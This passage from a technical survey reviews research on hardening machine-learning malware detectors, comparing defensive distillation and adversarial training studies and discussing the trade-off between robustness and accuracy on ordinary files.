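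*Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) nevertheless describes retraining as more effective than distillation, citing the fall from 73% to 67%. In the original figures, distillation did far better than retraining on attack success alone. Grosse and colleagues regarded their single round of retraining as a first step and suggested crafting new adversarial examples against each retrained network.

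### Windows programs in an emulator

In *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (2017), Stokes, Wang and colleagues tested distillation on behavioural features. A commercial anti-malware engine ran Windows programs in an emulator and recorded the text strings they unpacked into memory and the API calls they made. The researchers selected 50,000 binary features from these logs. They had about 2.4 million distinct feature vectors and trained networks with one to four hidden layers, using distillation temperatures of 2 and 10.

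The attacker in this study knows all the model's parameters and changes one feature at a time, up to 20. One strategy removes the feature that most strongly indicates malware, another adds the feature that most strongly indicates a benign program, and a third alternates between the two. Three other strategies choose at random among the same kinds of features, without ranking them by slope.

The attacks changed only feature vectors. Stokes and colleagues assumed that an attacker could rewrite the malware to do the same harm without a removed feature, but acknowledged that removing one might make the program harmless. The success rates for attacks that removed features may therefore be too high.

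Removing features was the best strategy against networks distilled at T = 10. Alternating between adding and removing features also did better than only adding them, and ranking features by slope worked better than choosing them at random. Against an undefended network with one hidden layer, no strategy succeeded on more than about 30% of the malware after 20 changes, and distillation at T = 10 lowered that maximum to about 20%. With four hidden layers, the maximum was only about 12% even without distillation, so distillation had much less to improve.

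Unlike Grosse and colleagues, the researchers found almost no loss of performance on unaltered files. The distilled networks also offered several thresholds with false-positive rates below 0.01%, the level the researchers wanted, while the undefended one-layer network offered none.

They compared distillation with two other defences:

- An ensemble of three or five networks, which decides by majority vote, did best. It held every strategy to about 12% with three networks and 10% with five, even though the attacker knew all of them. It costs more computation in training and in use.
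- Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, did worse than no defence at all.

Weight decay failed, although Stokes and colleagues had expected smaller weights to make the network smoother and so harder to fool. Distillation appeared to help, even though it inflates the logits and so tends to make the weights larger. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, but the study did not test for it.

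The later version, *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Detection Models*, gives the malware share as 43.8% and describes distillation more bluntly as "not that effective" on this data.

### A small data set and a failed detector

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, compared twelve attacks and four defences. Most of their evidence on distillation comes from 398 Android apps, half of them malicious, with 330 features based on permissions. Distillation at a temperature of T = 10 lowered accuracy from 93% to 91.6% and added no robustness. The table shows the share of malware that evaded detection, including malware the detector would have missed without an attack.

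| Attack | Undefended | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| Grosse and colleagues' attack | 100% | 100% |
| Removing malware features, ranked by slope | 100% | 100% |
| Removing and adding at random | 96.1% | 90.2% |
| Bit coordinate ascent (one feature per step) | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Bit gradient ascent (several features per step) | 11.7% | 100% |
| MalGAN (a second network generates the additions) | 77.1% | 95.8% |

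The test set held only about 100 apps, so one malicious app accounts for about two percentage points, and the loss of accuracy amounts to one or two apps. But the jump from 11.7% to 100% is too large to attribute to the small test set. Podschwadt and Takabi don't explain why bit gradient ascent, which had achieved nothing against the undefended detector, completely defeated the distilled one.

They also distilled a detector trained on DREBIN data reduced to 500 features, and report that it flagged every benign app as malware. They say this made evasion attacks superfluous, which would make more sense if the detector had classified all the malware as benign. The detector was useless in either case, and they suspected that the feature selection, the shortage of malware, or both were to blame.

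*Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar failure at T = 50. The detector, from the security company McAfee, used 491 features that count how often a program makes each API call. After distillation, it caught 57.7% of the altered malware, up from 30.4%, but its detection of unaltered malware fell from 88.3% to 57.3%, and it flagged 57.2% of clean files, up from 3.6%. Because it flagged about 57% of each group, its verdicts did not help distinguish malware from clean files.

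### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Features | Malware in the data | T | Evasion after distillation | Unaltered files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 545,333 binary, static | 4% | "high" | much lower | many more misses |
| Stokes and colleagues | 50,000 binary, behavioural | 44% | 2 and 10 | lower | little change |
| Podschwadt and Takabi, small set | 330 binary, permissions | 50% | 10 | same or higher | slightly worse |
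| Podschwadt and Takabi, DREBIN | 500 binary, static | 4% | 10 | not measured | useless |
| Huang and colleagues | 491 call counts | 50% | 50 | lower | useless |

The results disagree partly because the attacker could add more features in one study than in the other. Grosse and colleagues' attack could add up to 20 features to an app and needed about 14 or 15 on average, so a defence that raised the number needed by a few would push many apps over the limit. On Podschwadt and Takabi's small set, the same attack could add 25 and needed about 14. If distillation had raised that to 18, every app could still have evaded detection, and the table would show 100% in both columns.

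The protection from distillation also depends on the temperature, T. Grosse and colleagues compared their 40% with the roughly 5% that Papernot and colleagues had reported on images, but the 5% was measured at T = 100, and the protection was much weaker at low temperatures. In the example detector, ideal distillation reduces the slope at the unmodified malware to about 3×10⁻⁴ at T = 2 and 4×10⁻¹⁸ at T = 10. At T = 50, the slope would be about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The temperatures in Stokes and colleagues' study may have been too low to hide the gradient completely.

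The studies may not have tested the same defence. Papernot and colleagues trained the teacher at the high temperature, but Grosse and colleagues describe starting from their ordinary classifiers and raising the temperature only to produce the soft labels. Huang and colleagues also say they trained the first model as usual, and *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the method the same way.

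In the example, the ordinary detector gives the malware a score of 4, which becomes a probability of 0.60 at T = 10. A second network that reproduces 0.60 at T = 10 also has a score of 4, whereas the original method would produce 40. Ideal training would therefore reproduce the ordinary detector, with the same gradients and weaknesses.

Real training would probably give a worse result because the soft labels are so close together. At T = 50, a score of 4 becomes a probability of 0.52 and a score of −4 becomes 0.48. If the second network's output is just 0.02 too low, a confident detection falls to 0.50, which is an even chance. This could explain the collapse in Huang and colleagues' experiment and the extra misses in Grosse and colleagues', but it is an inference from their descriptions that neither group tested.

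The choice of attack also limits what can be concluded from the favourable results. Grosse and colleagues ranked features by the slope of the network's output probabilities, as did Stokes and colleagues. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists this type of attack as one that distilled networks resist. None of the four studies adapted an attack to the distilled detector, for example by dividing its logits by T. Grosse and colleagues' algorithm also stops when no permitted feature has a positive slope, so if the slopes were rounded to zero, the failed attack would count as successful protection.

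### Proposed reasons for the weaker effect

Grosse and colleagues did not settle the causes, and asked whether distillation could work on "discrete, sparse and unbalanced data". Any of those properties could explain why distillation had a smaller effect on malware than on images, as could the fact that a detector has only two classes. But the comparison with images is unreliable, because most of the apparent protection on images was gradient masking. Distillation may have hidden the gradient less well on malware, with no difference in real protection.

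An attacker who adds a permission changes a feature from 0 to 1, and the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to the effect of such a large jump. This is a good reason not to expect small slopes to protect a detector, but it remains conjecture as an explanation of the measured results. Stokes and colleagues saw evasion fall on purely binary features, while Huang and colleagues' detector remained vulnerable even though it used call counts, which can change by smaller steps.

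**Sparse vectors.** The average DREBIN app has 48 of the 545,333 features, and the attacker can choose from more than 230,000 manifest features to add. With so many candidates, some are likely to push the score towards benign. Using fewer features may not help, however. When Grosse and colleagues trained only on manifest features, the attack success rate rose as high as 99%, and they concluded that each remaining feature had gained influence. Podschwadt and Takabi found their 500-feature DREBIN detector relatively hard to evade before distillation, with the same type of attack succeeding 33% of the time. They suggested that feature selection had left the attacker fewer features to work with. These findings suggest opposite effects, and neither study varied sparsity alone.

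With only two classes, a soft label holds a single number, the first network's confidence, so the second network has less to learn from it than it would with more classes. This would matter if distillation worked through the relations between classes, but the growth of the logits may explain the evidence Papernot and colleagues gave for that mechanism.

There is good reason to expect distillation at moderate temperatures to mask gradients less in a two-class malware detector than in an image network. In a two-class detector, the slope of the malware probability p along each feature is the slope of the score times p(1 − p), a factor that is the same for every feature. Shrinking that factor doesn't change how an attack ranks the features until rounding destroys the ranking. Attacks on image networks can also be misled by irrelevant changes in the logits of unlikely classes, and a two-class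 detector has no such classes. Nobody seems to have tested this by distilling the same detector with two classes and then with many, for instance by using malware families as labels.

A shortage of malware samples is fairly consistent with the harm distillation did to performance on unaltered files. Distillation hurt that performance in both experiments on DREBIN, where malware is scarce, but barely reduced it for Stokes and colleagues, who had about a million malicious feature vectors. However, Huang and colleagues trained on nearly equal numbers of malicious and clean programs, and their distilled detector still failed. The shortage may make distillation more harmful, but it cannot be the only cause, and it does not explain how much malware evades detection after an attack.

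Few, if any, malware experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to use defensive distillation. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey, mentions it as a low-overhead measure with known weaknesses against adaptive attacks. Research on hardening detectors has largely moved to adversarial training, which Bostani and colleagues studied in experiments on Android. Distillation is used differently in image recognition. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) cites recent work that makes a teacher network robust through adversarial training, then uses distillation to pass that robustness on to a second network.

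## How adversarial training is done for programs

In adversarial training, unlike in distillation, the detector learns from altered inputs. For images, this mostly takes extra computation. For programs, the defender also has to decide which changes to allow, how to search through them, and whether each altered example must be a working file.

### An attack inside every training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ (the weights and biases) that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model is about an input x whose true label is y. Adversarial training replaces each input's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

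min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

E is the average over the data, and S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the defender allows the attacker to use. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches S(x) for the version the current model gets most wrong. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts θ to reduce the loss on that version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put adversarial training in this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They took it from robust optimisation, where such formulas go back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

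In the example detector, let S(x) contain every version of the malware with any of *c*, *d* and *e* added. The usual loss for malware is log(1 + exp(−score)), which is 0.02 at the original score of 4. The inner search finds the version with all three additions, which scores −1 and has a loss of 1.31. The outer step then raises the bias and the weight of every feature in this version by the same amount. If that amount is 0.4, *a* and *b* go to 3.4 and 2.4, *c*, *d* and *e* go to −0.6, −1.6 and −1.6, and the bias goes to −0.6. The altered malware now scores 1.4, so the detector catches it. With the same settings, a step on the unaltered malware would have moved the weights only about a fortieth as far, because the detector was already confident about it.

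The harmless program with *b* and *d* now scores 0.2 and becomes a false alarm, as it did after the earlier change of weights by hand. Each training batch therefore also includes harmless programs, which push the weights back down when they score too high. The attack then starts again on the new weights.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made adversarial training practical. Earlier researchers had trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but each adversarial image required a slow optimisation. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient per image, so Goodfellow and colleagues could keep making new examples against the current version of the model. They gave clean and adversarial images equal weight in the loss. On handwritten digits, the network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.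 Training with random noise of the same size left that error rate at 86% or more, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out.

Adversarial retraining, such as the single round used by Grosse and colleagues, does not keep generating new adversarial examples as the model changes. The retrained model may resist the examples in the added batch, but an attacker can search for others that exploit its new weights.

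If the loss in the min-max formula is small enough for every x′ in S(x), no permitted change can fool the model on that input. But a defender can only claim this guarantee if the inner search finds the worst x′. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step changes learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD, which takes many steps, so they trained against PGD instead. To check whether PGD was stopping at poor solutions, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It ended in many different places, but the losses there were very similar. This is good evidence that gradient searches on images rarely miss a much worse x′, though it cannot rule out an isolated one.

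The evidence for the outer step is also partly experimental. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, implies that if the loss is smooth enough, adjusting θ to reduce the loss at the worst x′ also reduces the worst-case loss. Common neural networks are not that smooth, and the search only finds x′ approximately, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training. Against the strongest direct attacks tested, the resulting networks classified 89.3% of digits and 45.8% of small colour images correctly. Network size mattered a lot, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned only to give every image the same label.

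### What changes when the input is a program

For images, the set of allowed variants S(x) usually contains everything within a small distance of the original, because a person would see the same picture. Distance is a poor guide for programs, since malware with a thousand harmless features added may do exactly the same damage. People training feature-based detectors therefore usually define S(x) by the kind of change, and mostly allow added features. They also alter only the malware in the training data, because the makers of benign software have no reason to want it flagged.

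Each binary feature that the attacker could add to a program doubles the number of possible versions. If a program contains 100 of 22,761 possible features and the attacker can add any of the others, it has 2²²⁶⁶¹ possible versions.

Gradients are a poor guide to the effect of changing a feature from 0 to 1. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) notes that finding the best set of discrete changes is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Some cases are easy, as in the example, where an attacker can sort the permitted features by weight. But if each piece of borrowed code brings several features, some of which other pieces also bring, choosing the best few pieces is hard even against a linear detector.

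Because of the inverse feature-mapping problem, the defender also cannot easily tell whether the best vector matches a working program. The defender's simulated attacker can therefore miss a damaging change that a real attacker would find, which leaves a gap in the detector. It can also use changes that no real attacker could make, which lowers the detector's accuracy without improving its defense against real attacks.

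### Searching binary features

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) adapted the min-max method to binary features. They used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign Windows programs and recorded which of 22,761 API calls each one contained as a binary vector. At every training step, they replaced the malware in the batch with adversarial versions made against the current network and left the benign programs unchanged. The attacker could add any call but could not remove existing ones. The attacks changed only the vectors, on the assumption that adding calls to a program would leave its behaviour intact.

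They tried four ways to carry out the inner search, each with 50 steps:

- Fixed rounding lets every feature take values between 0 and 1, moves each by 0.02 per step in the direction that raises the loss, and finally rounds to 0 or 1 at a fixed threshold.
- Random rounding does the same but draws a new threshold for each feature, so a value of 0.3 becomes 1 with a probability of 30%.
- Bit gradient ascent stays on whole features. At each step it adds all those whose slope is at least the root-mean-square slope across the features.
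- Bit coordinate ascent adds only the feature with the steepest slope at each step.

They also trained a network with Grosse and colleagues' attack, which raises the benign output instead of the loss. The table shows the percentage of test malware that evaded each network, including malware that the network missed without an attack. The last column is explained below.

| Trained with | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Bit gradient | Bit coordinate | Grosse attack | Coverage |
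|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 | 1.0 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 | 2.6 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Bit gradient | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 | 3.5 |
| Bit coordinate | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 | 1.0 |
| Grosse attack | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 1.6 |

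Each network resisted the attack it was trained on, but only the network trained with random rounding resisted all the other attacks fairly well. Random rounding differs from fixed rounding only for features that end between 0 and 1, which happens when a feature's slope changes direction during the search. For those features, the same malware can produce a different adversarial version each time it is used in training.

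Bit coordinate ascent was a weak attack and a poor basis for training. It can add at most 50 features, while the rounding methods move every feature at once and can add any number, so the attacks in the table are not held to the same limit. The search may also get stuck. Under the published formula, it ranks removals alongside additions, then restores any feature it has removed. In the example, the steepest change is removing *a*, with a weight of 3, so the search would remove *a*, put it back, and do the same at every later step. Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not discuss this, but it would be consistent with how few new versions the method produced.

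They measured that with the blind-spot covering number, which is in principle the share of all permitted versions that the training visits. Finding that share would have required too much computation, so they counted the distinct malware vectors seen during training, using a compact approximate record, and divided by the number of original vectors. This ratio is the coverage in the table. Average evasion over the five attacks falls from 88% for ordinary training to 12% for random rounding, and it never rises from a network with lower coverage to one with higher coverage.

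The ordering is suggestive, but it comes from just six networks. A coverage of 4 is also a tiny part of S(x), which can contain more than 2²⁰’⁰⁰⁰ versions, so the network must have generalised from a few altered programs to many that it never saw. Coverage does not show whether the versions counted were the dangerous ones, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for where the versions lie relative to benign programs.

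Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.9% to 91.3% with random rounding. But the false-positive rate rose from 8.2% to 11.8%, so the network may detect more unaltered malware partly because it labels more files of every kind as malware. That change cannot explain most of the fall in evasion from 99.7% to 7% or less. Even the original 8.2% is far too high for a product that scans thousands of files, and the study does not report how the networks compare at a lower, equal false-positive rate.

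### Training on real, rewritten programs

For detectors that read raw bytes, a defender cannot just switch features on. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained MalConv on Windows programs altered by three existing attacks:

- *Instruction rewriting* replaces or reorders machine instructions without changing what they do.
- *Code displacement* moves blocks of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
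- *Appended data* adds bytes at the end of the file that the program never runs.

All three methods use the detector's gradient to choose changes that make the file look more benign. With the original settings, instruction rewriting took an average of 4,424 seconds per program. One pass through the training data needed 55,000 batches with four adversarial examples each, so generating them would have taken about 31 years on a single machine.

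Lucas and colleagues shortened adversarial training in several ways. Attacks in earlier work could make up to 200 passes over a program, but most of the progress came early, so the researchers stopped after 1 to 10. They also fixed rare cases in which the attack code ran for days, which cut the average time for five passes from 2,116 to 132 seconds for instruction rewriting and from 233 to 63 seconds for code displacement. They then spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes on thirteen servers. Each process fetched the latest weights, altered one program and sent the result to a central trainer. With these changes, one training pass through the data took between one and ten days instead of several months.

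They started from a trained detector and continued training it with batches that were half original and half altered programs. To test the result, they attacked 100 malicious programs that were not used in training, this time with up to 200 passes. They set each detector's threshold to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the attack success rates below and the detection rates on unaltered malware are all for the same operating point.

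| Trained on | Success of code displacement | Success of instruction rewriting | Success of appended data | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs only | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Code displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| Instruction rewriting | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Appended data (1% of file size) | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |
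| Arbitrary byte changes | 67% | 22% | 54% | 86% |

The figures for code displacement and instruction rewriting are averages over training runs with different limits on the number of passes. The best single runs cut the success rates of those attacks to 5% and 6%.

There is strong evidence that training on short attacks can protect against longer attacks of the same kind. When Lucas and colleagues trained with one pass of code displacement per example, the success rate of longer displacement attacks fell from 90% to 30%. With ten passes, it fell to 9%. Making each example took 28 seconds with one pass and 101 seconds with ten. They did not train on the full 200-pass attacks, which could have taken months or years, so nobody knows how much more protection that would have given.

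Training with random alterations worked much less well than training with alterations guided by the gradient, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found with images. Randomly displacing code lowered the attack success rate only from 90% to 78%. Guided displacement with the same number of passes lowered it to 13% and took at most about a fifth longer.

Stopping the training early would also have exaggerated how much it reduced detection of unaltered malware. After 10,000 batches, code-displacement training had already produced most of its protection, but detection of unaltered malware had dropped from 96% to 90%. It recovered to 95% by the end of the full pass. Including training examples that had grown by 3% and 5% from appended data caused a lasting drop, to 17%. The threshold needed to keep false alarms at 0.1% was then so high that all three attacks succeeded 94% of the time.

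The results apply to 32-bit programs that were not packed (compressed or encrypted to hide their code), because the attacks work only on such files. All 100 test programs were also smaller than 512 kilobytes.

### Cheap vectors or working files

The last row of the table comes from a deliberately unrealistic method. Lucas and colleagues changed up to 1% of each file's bytes, choosing those with the most influence on the detector's output, and did not try to keep the program working. Training on these files made the detector somewhat harder to evade with all three real attacks, but it detected less unaltered malware than after any other training run in the table.

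Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect both effects. If the defender ignores side-effect features, a detector that withstands the worst vector in the permitted range also withstands every working program in that range. However, the detector may lose accuracy in learning to withstand versions that nobody can build. The argument is sound, but it requires the true worst vector, which an approximate search may not find.

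One method is meant to make the search for adversarial examples more dependable by adding a second network that scores how unusual an input looks. The simulated attacker has to keep this score low while fooling the detector. If the penalty for looking unusual is strong enough and both networks are smooth, the attacker's objective has a single peak, which a gradient search can reach. With a weaker penalty, the search may still stop at a poor solution. Each step runs three variants of projected gradient descent (PGD) and keeps the most damaging result. On one Android dataset, the hardened detector was over 83.45% accurate against 27 attacks, although an attack that imitated several benign apps still evaded it more often.

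Feature-space examples take relatively little computation to generate, but the amount grows with the number of attack steps. Each PGD step needs its own gradient computation, so a 50-step attack adds about 50 such computations for the malware in each batch. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reduced this computation for an Android detector with about 1.46 million binary features by adapting "free" adversarial training, which uses the same gradient computation to update both the altered input and the model.

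Adversarial examples that are working files take far longer to make. For Android apps, Bostani and colleagues put the time at over 200 seconds per realistic example, against less than 0.1 seconds for one in feature space. Defenders may therefore prepare the files in advance. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes an experiment that made new PGD examples within each training step but had to run an attack on real binaries before training began. Files made in advance can't be adapted to the model's weights as they change, so the procedure loses some of what distinguishes adversarial training from retraining.

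As a compromise, the defender can record in advance which features each available code change adds, so that the inner search can combine changes without rebuilding the app every time. McFadden and colleagues used this approach to compare two attackers for the inner search. Both had full access to the detector and could add the same pieces of benign code, but one chose pieces greedily and the other had learned a strategy by trial and error. Training against the learned attacker kept both attackers' success rates below 17%. A detector trained against the greedy attacker was more than five times as vulnerable to the learned one.

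## Why adversarial training costs accuracy on ordinary files

Attackers alter malware to make it look harmless, and adversarial training teaches the detector to classify the altered files as malware. If harmless programs resemble those files, the detector will start to flag them too.

### When malware can match a harmless program

The argument that some cost is unavoidable has three premises:

1. The detector's verdict depends only on a program's feature vector, so two programs with the same vector get the same verdict.
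2. Permitted changes can give some malware the vector v and leave it working.
3. Some harmless programs also have the vector v.

Feature extraction has removed whatever set the altered malware apart from those harmless programs, so the detector must either miss the malware or flag the harmless programs. A larger network, more data or a better search for adversarial examples makes no difference.

Suppose a harmless messaging app has all the features *a* to *e* of the example detector. Malware with *a* and *b* gets the same vector by adding *c*, *d* and *e*. The original detector gives both programs a score of −1 and misses the malware. Any other set of weights would also give them equal scores.

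How much accuracy the detector loses depends on how many harmless programs share a feature vector with altered malware. In the extreme case, the attacker can give malware the same mix of vectors as harmless software. The detector then flags altered malware exactly as often as it flags harmless files, so at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches 1% of the attacks.

The second and third premises can fail. An attacker who can only add features cannot make malware match a harmless program that lacks something the malware needs. A tight limit on changes also helps the defender, since two additions would not be enough to match the messaging app. A defender who collects more features, for instance by running programs in a sandbox, may also find a difference that the old features did not capture.

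### Evidence from Flash malware

*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) tested the argument on Flash files, which websites then used for animations and games. The detectors counted structural elements and calls to system functions, and used the 50 counts that best separated malicious from benign files. The data contained 6,635 files, a third of them malicious. The simulated attacker could only add content. The researchers altered feature vectors and built only a few working files by hand.

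At a false-positive rate of 5%, an attacker making 100 changes completely evaded the support vector machines. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, still caught about 40% of the altered malware. That may overstate its resistance, because the attacks came from a substitute model. Maiorca and colleagues then retrained with 3,000 altered vectors added to the training data, which helped only a little.

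To explain the failure, they split the rise in error under attack into two parts:

E′(f\*) − E(f\*) = [E′(f′) − E(f\*)] + [E′(f\*) − E′(f′)]

Suppose the best possible detector for ordinary files has an error rate of 2% on those files and 40% under attack, a gap of 38 percentage points. If the best possible detector for attacked files has an error rate of 25% under attack, retraining could close at most 15 points of that gap. The other 23 points come from the features the detectors use, and only better features would remove them.

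Maiorca and colleagues could not measure these errors directly, so they estimated how much the attack increased the overlap between malicious and harmless files. Their measure, the rise in an upper bound on the unavoidable error, cannot exceed 0.5.

| Changes allowed | Attack on the original detector | Attack on the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.131 |

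Attacks on the retrained detector ended up closer to harmless files, as the overlap argument predicts. But the values are well below 0.5, and the calculation assumes that both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The researchers concluded that altered malware can become indistinguishable from harmless files, which is a stronger claim than these values support. They also retrained only once, so full adversarial training might have recovered more.

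Retraining barely affected performance on unaltered files. The researchers' explanation is that the altered training examples still differed considerably from harmless files. The study is therefore evidence that overlap leads to missed malware, but not that hardening causes false alarms.

### False alarms without an exact match

Hardening can cause false alarms even when no harmless program has the same vector as the altered malware. Suppose hardening sets the weights of *c*, *d* and *e* in the example detector to −1. The altered malware now scores 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the detector catches it. But the score of a harmless program with *a*, *d* and *e* rises from 3 − 2 − 2 − 1 = −2 to 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the detector now flags it by mistake.

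This false alarm is avoidable, because the harmless program lacks *b* and *c*. The defender could instead set the weight of *c* to 0 and leave *d* and *e* at −2. The altered malware would score 0, which still counts as malware, and the harmless program would stay at −2. However, another harmless program with *a*, *c* and *d* would rise from −1 to 0 and be flagged as malware. Which weights cause the fewest false alarms depends on which harmless programs are common.

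A more flexible model could flag every program that has both *a* and *b* and judge all others by the original score. It would catch the malware no matter what the attacker added and pass both of these harmless programs. The only new false alarms would be harmless programs with both *a* and *b*, such as the messaging app.

Even a small rise in the false-positive rate matters when a detector scans many files. The table shows a hypothetical scan of a million harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones, in which the detector catches 95% of the malicious files.

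| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9% |

For every million benign files scanned, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate adds 1,000 false alarms. The 3.6-point increase in Al-Dujaili and colleagues' best hardened network would add 36,000.

PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, introduced a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) in *One Detector Fits All*. They tuned their detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1% and ran it on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It averaged 2.18 false alarms and 2.48 malicious packages a day. For a company that used only 1,596 packages, they could set the rate at 10% and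 still get only 1.24 false alarms a day. A repository can therefore tolerate a much smaller rise in the false-positive rate from hardening a detector than a company can.

### Theories of the trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness necessarily lowers accuracy in one simple setting. Each input has a strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the true class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, which follow bell curves with a variance of 1 and a mean of +η for one class and −η for the other. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of enough of them identifies the class more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training relies on them. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can turn a mean of +η into −η, making the weak features indicate the wrong class.

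In this setting, a classifier with an error rate of at most δ on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 95% robust accuracy.

The number 19 comes from the overlap argument. With the two classes labeled malware and benign, 95% of the malware has a strong feature that points to malware and weak features that point to benign after the attack. Exactly the same pattern appears in 5% of ordinary benign inputs, whose strong feature happens to be misleading. A detector that flags this pattern catches 95% of the altered malware and falsely flags 5% of the benign inputs, a ratio of 19 to 1. By the same calculation, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could catch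 at most 1.9% of the altered malware.

That bound depends heavily on how reliable the strong feature is. If it were right 99.9% of the time, the ratio would be 999 to 1, and a detector could catch 99.9% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. So a malware detector's limit depends in practice on the reliability of the best evidence an attacker cannot change. Tsipras and colleagues also assume an attacker who can reverse every weak feature, which may be impossible without breaking the program.

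Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack differently:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary. The equation holds for any classifier and does not imply a trade-off, since both errors could be zero.

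In one published example, no classifier can have both zero natural error (mistakes on unaltered inputs) and zero robust error (mistakes under attack). The inputs lie on a line divided into stretches that alternate between two classes, each stretch as long as the attacker's largest shift. A classifier that labels every stretch correctly has no natural error, but the attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stretch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The equivalent for malware is a detector that flags every file, which no attacker can evade but which is unusable because it also flags every harmless file.

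The TRADES training method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the model's output differs between an input and its worst altered version. The defender sets the weight of the penalty. In the example, a very small weight leads to the accurate but fragile classifier, and a very large one leads to the classifier that always answers "positive".

Two replies in 2020 argued that these examples do not explain the accuracy that image classifiers lose. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four image datasets. Leaving aside a few duplicates and very noisy images, the closest pair from different classes in every dataset was at least three times as far apart as the usual attack budget. They proved that if the classes are at least twice the budget apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class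 makes no errors on ordinary or altered inputs. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' setting overlap, so the proof does not apply there.

Yang and colleagues blamed the training methods instead. Their adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of its CIFAR10 training images correctly but only 83.51% of new ones. An ordinarily trained network classified 93.81% of new images correctly. They also adversarially trained a network on pictures of house numbers. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised its accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% on ordinary images and from 54.17% to 57.90% under attack. Both improved, so at least part of the original loss in accuracy was avoidable.

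Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) traced a loss of accuracy to limited data in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They studied linear models for which a perfect and fully robust solution exists, and found that adding altered examples, all correctly labelled, could still raise the error on ordinary inputs.

Fitting an altered example can increase a model's error on ordinary data. Suppose the true effect of one feature is 1 and that of another is 0, and the training data contain neither, so the model gives both a weight of 0. Adversarial training then adds an altered example that contains both features, for which the correct output is 1. If the model fits it with the smallest possible weights, each feature gets 0.5. This halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error in the second. If the second feature varies much more than the first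 in ordinary data, the overall error rises.

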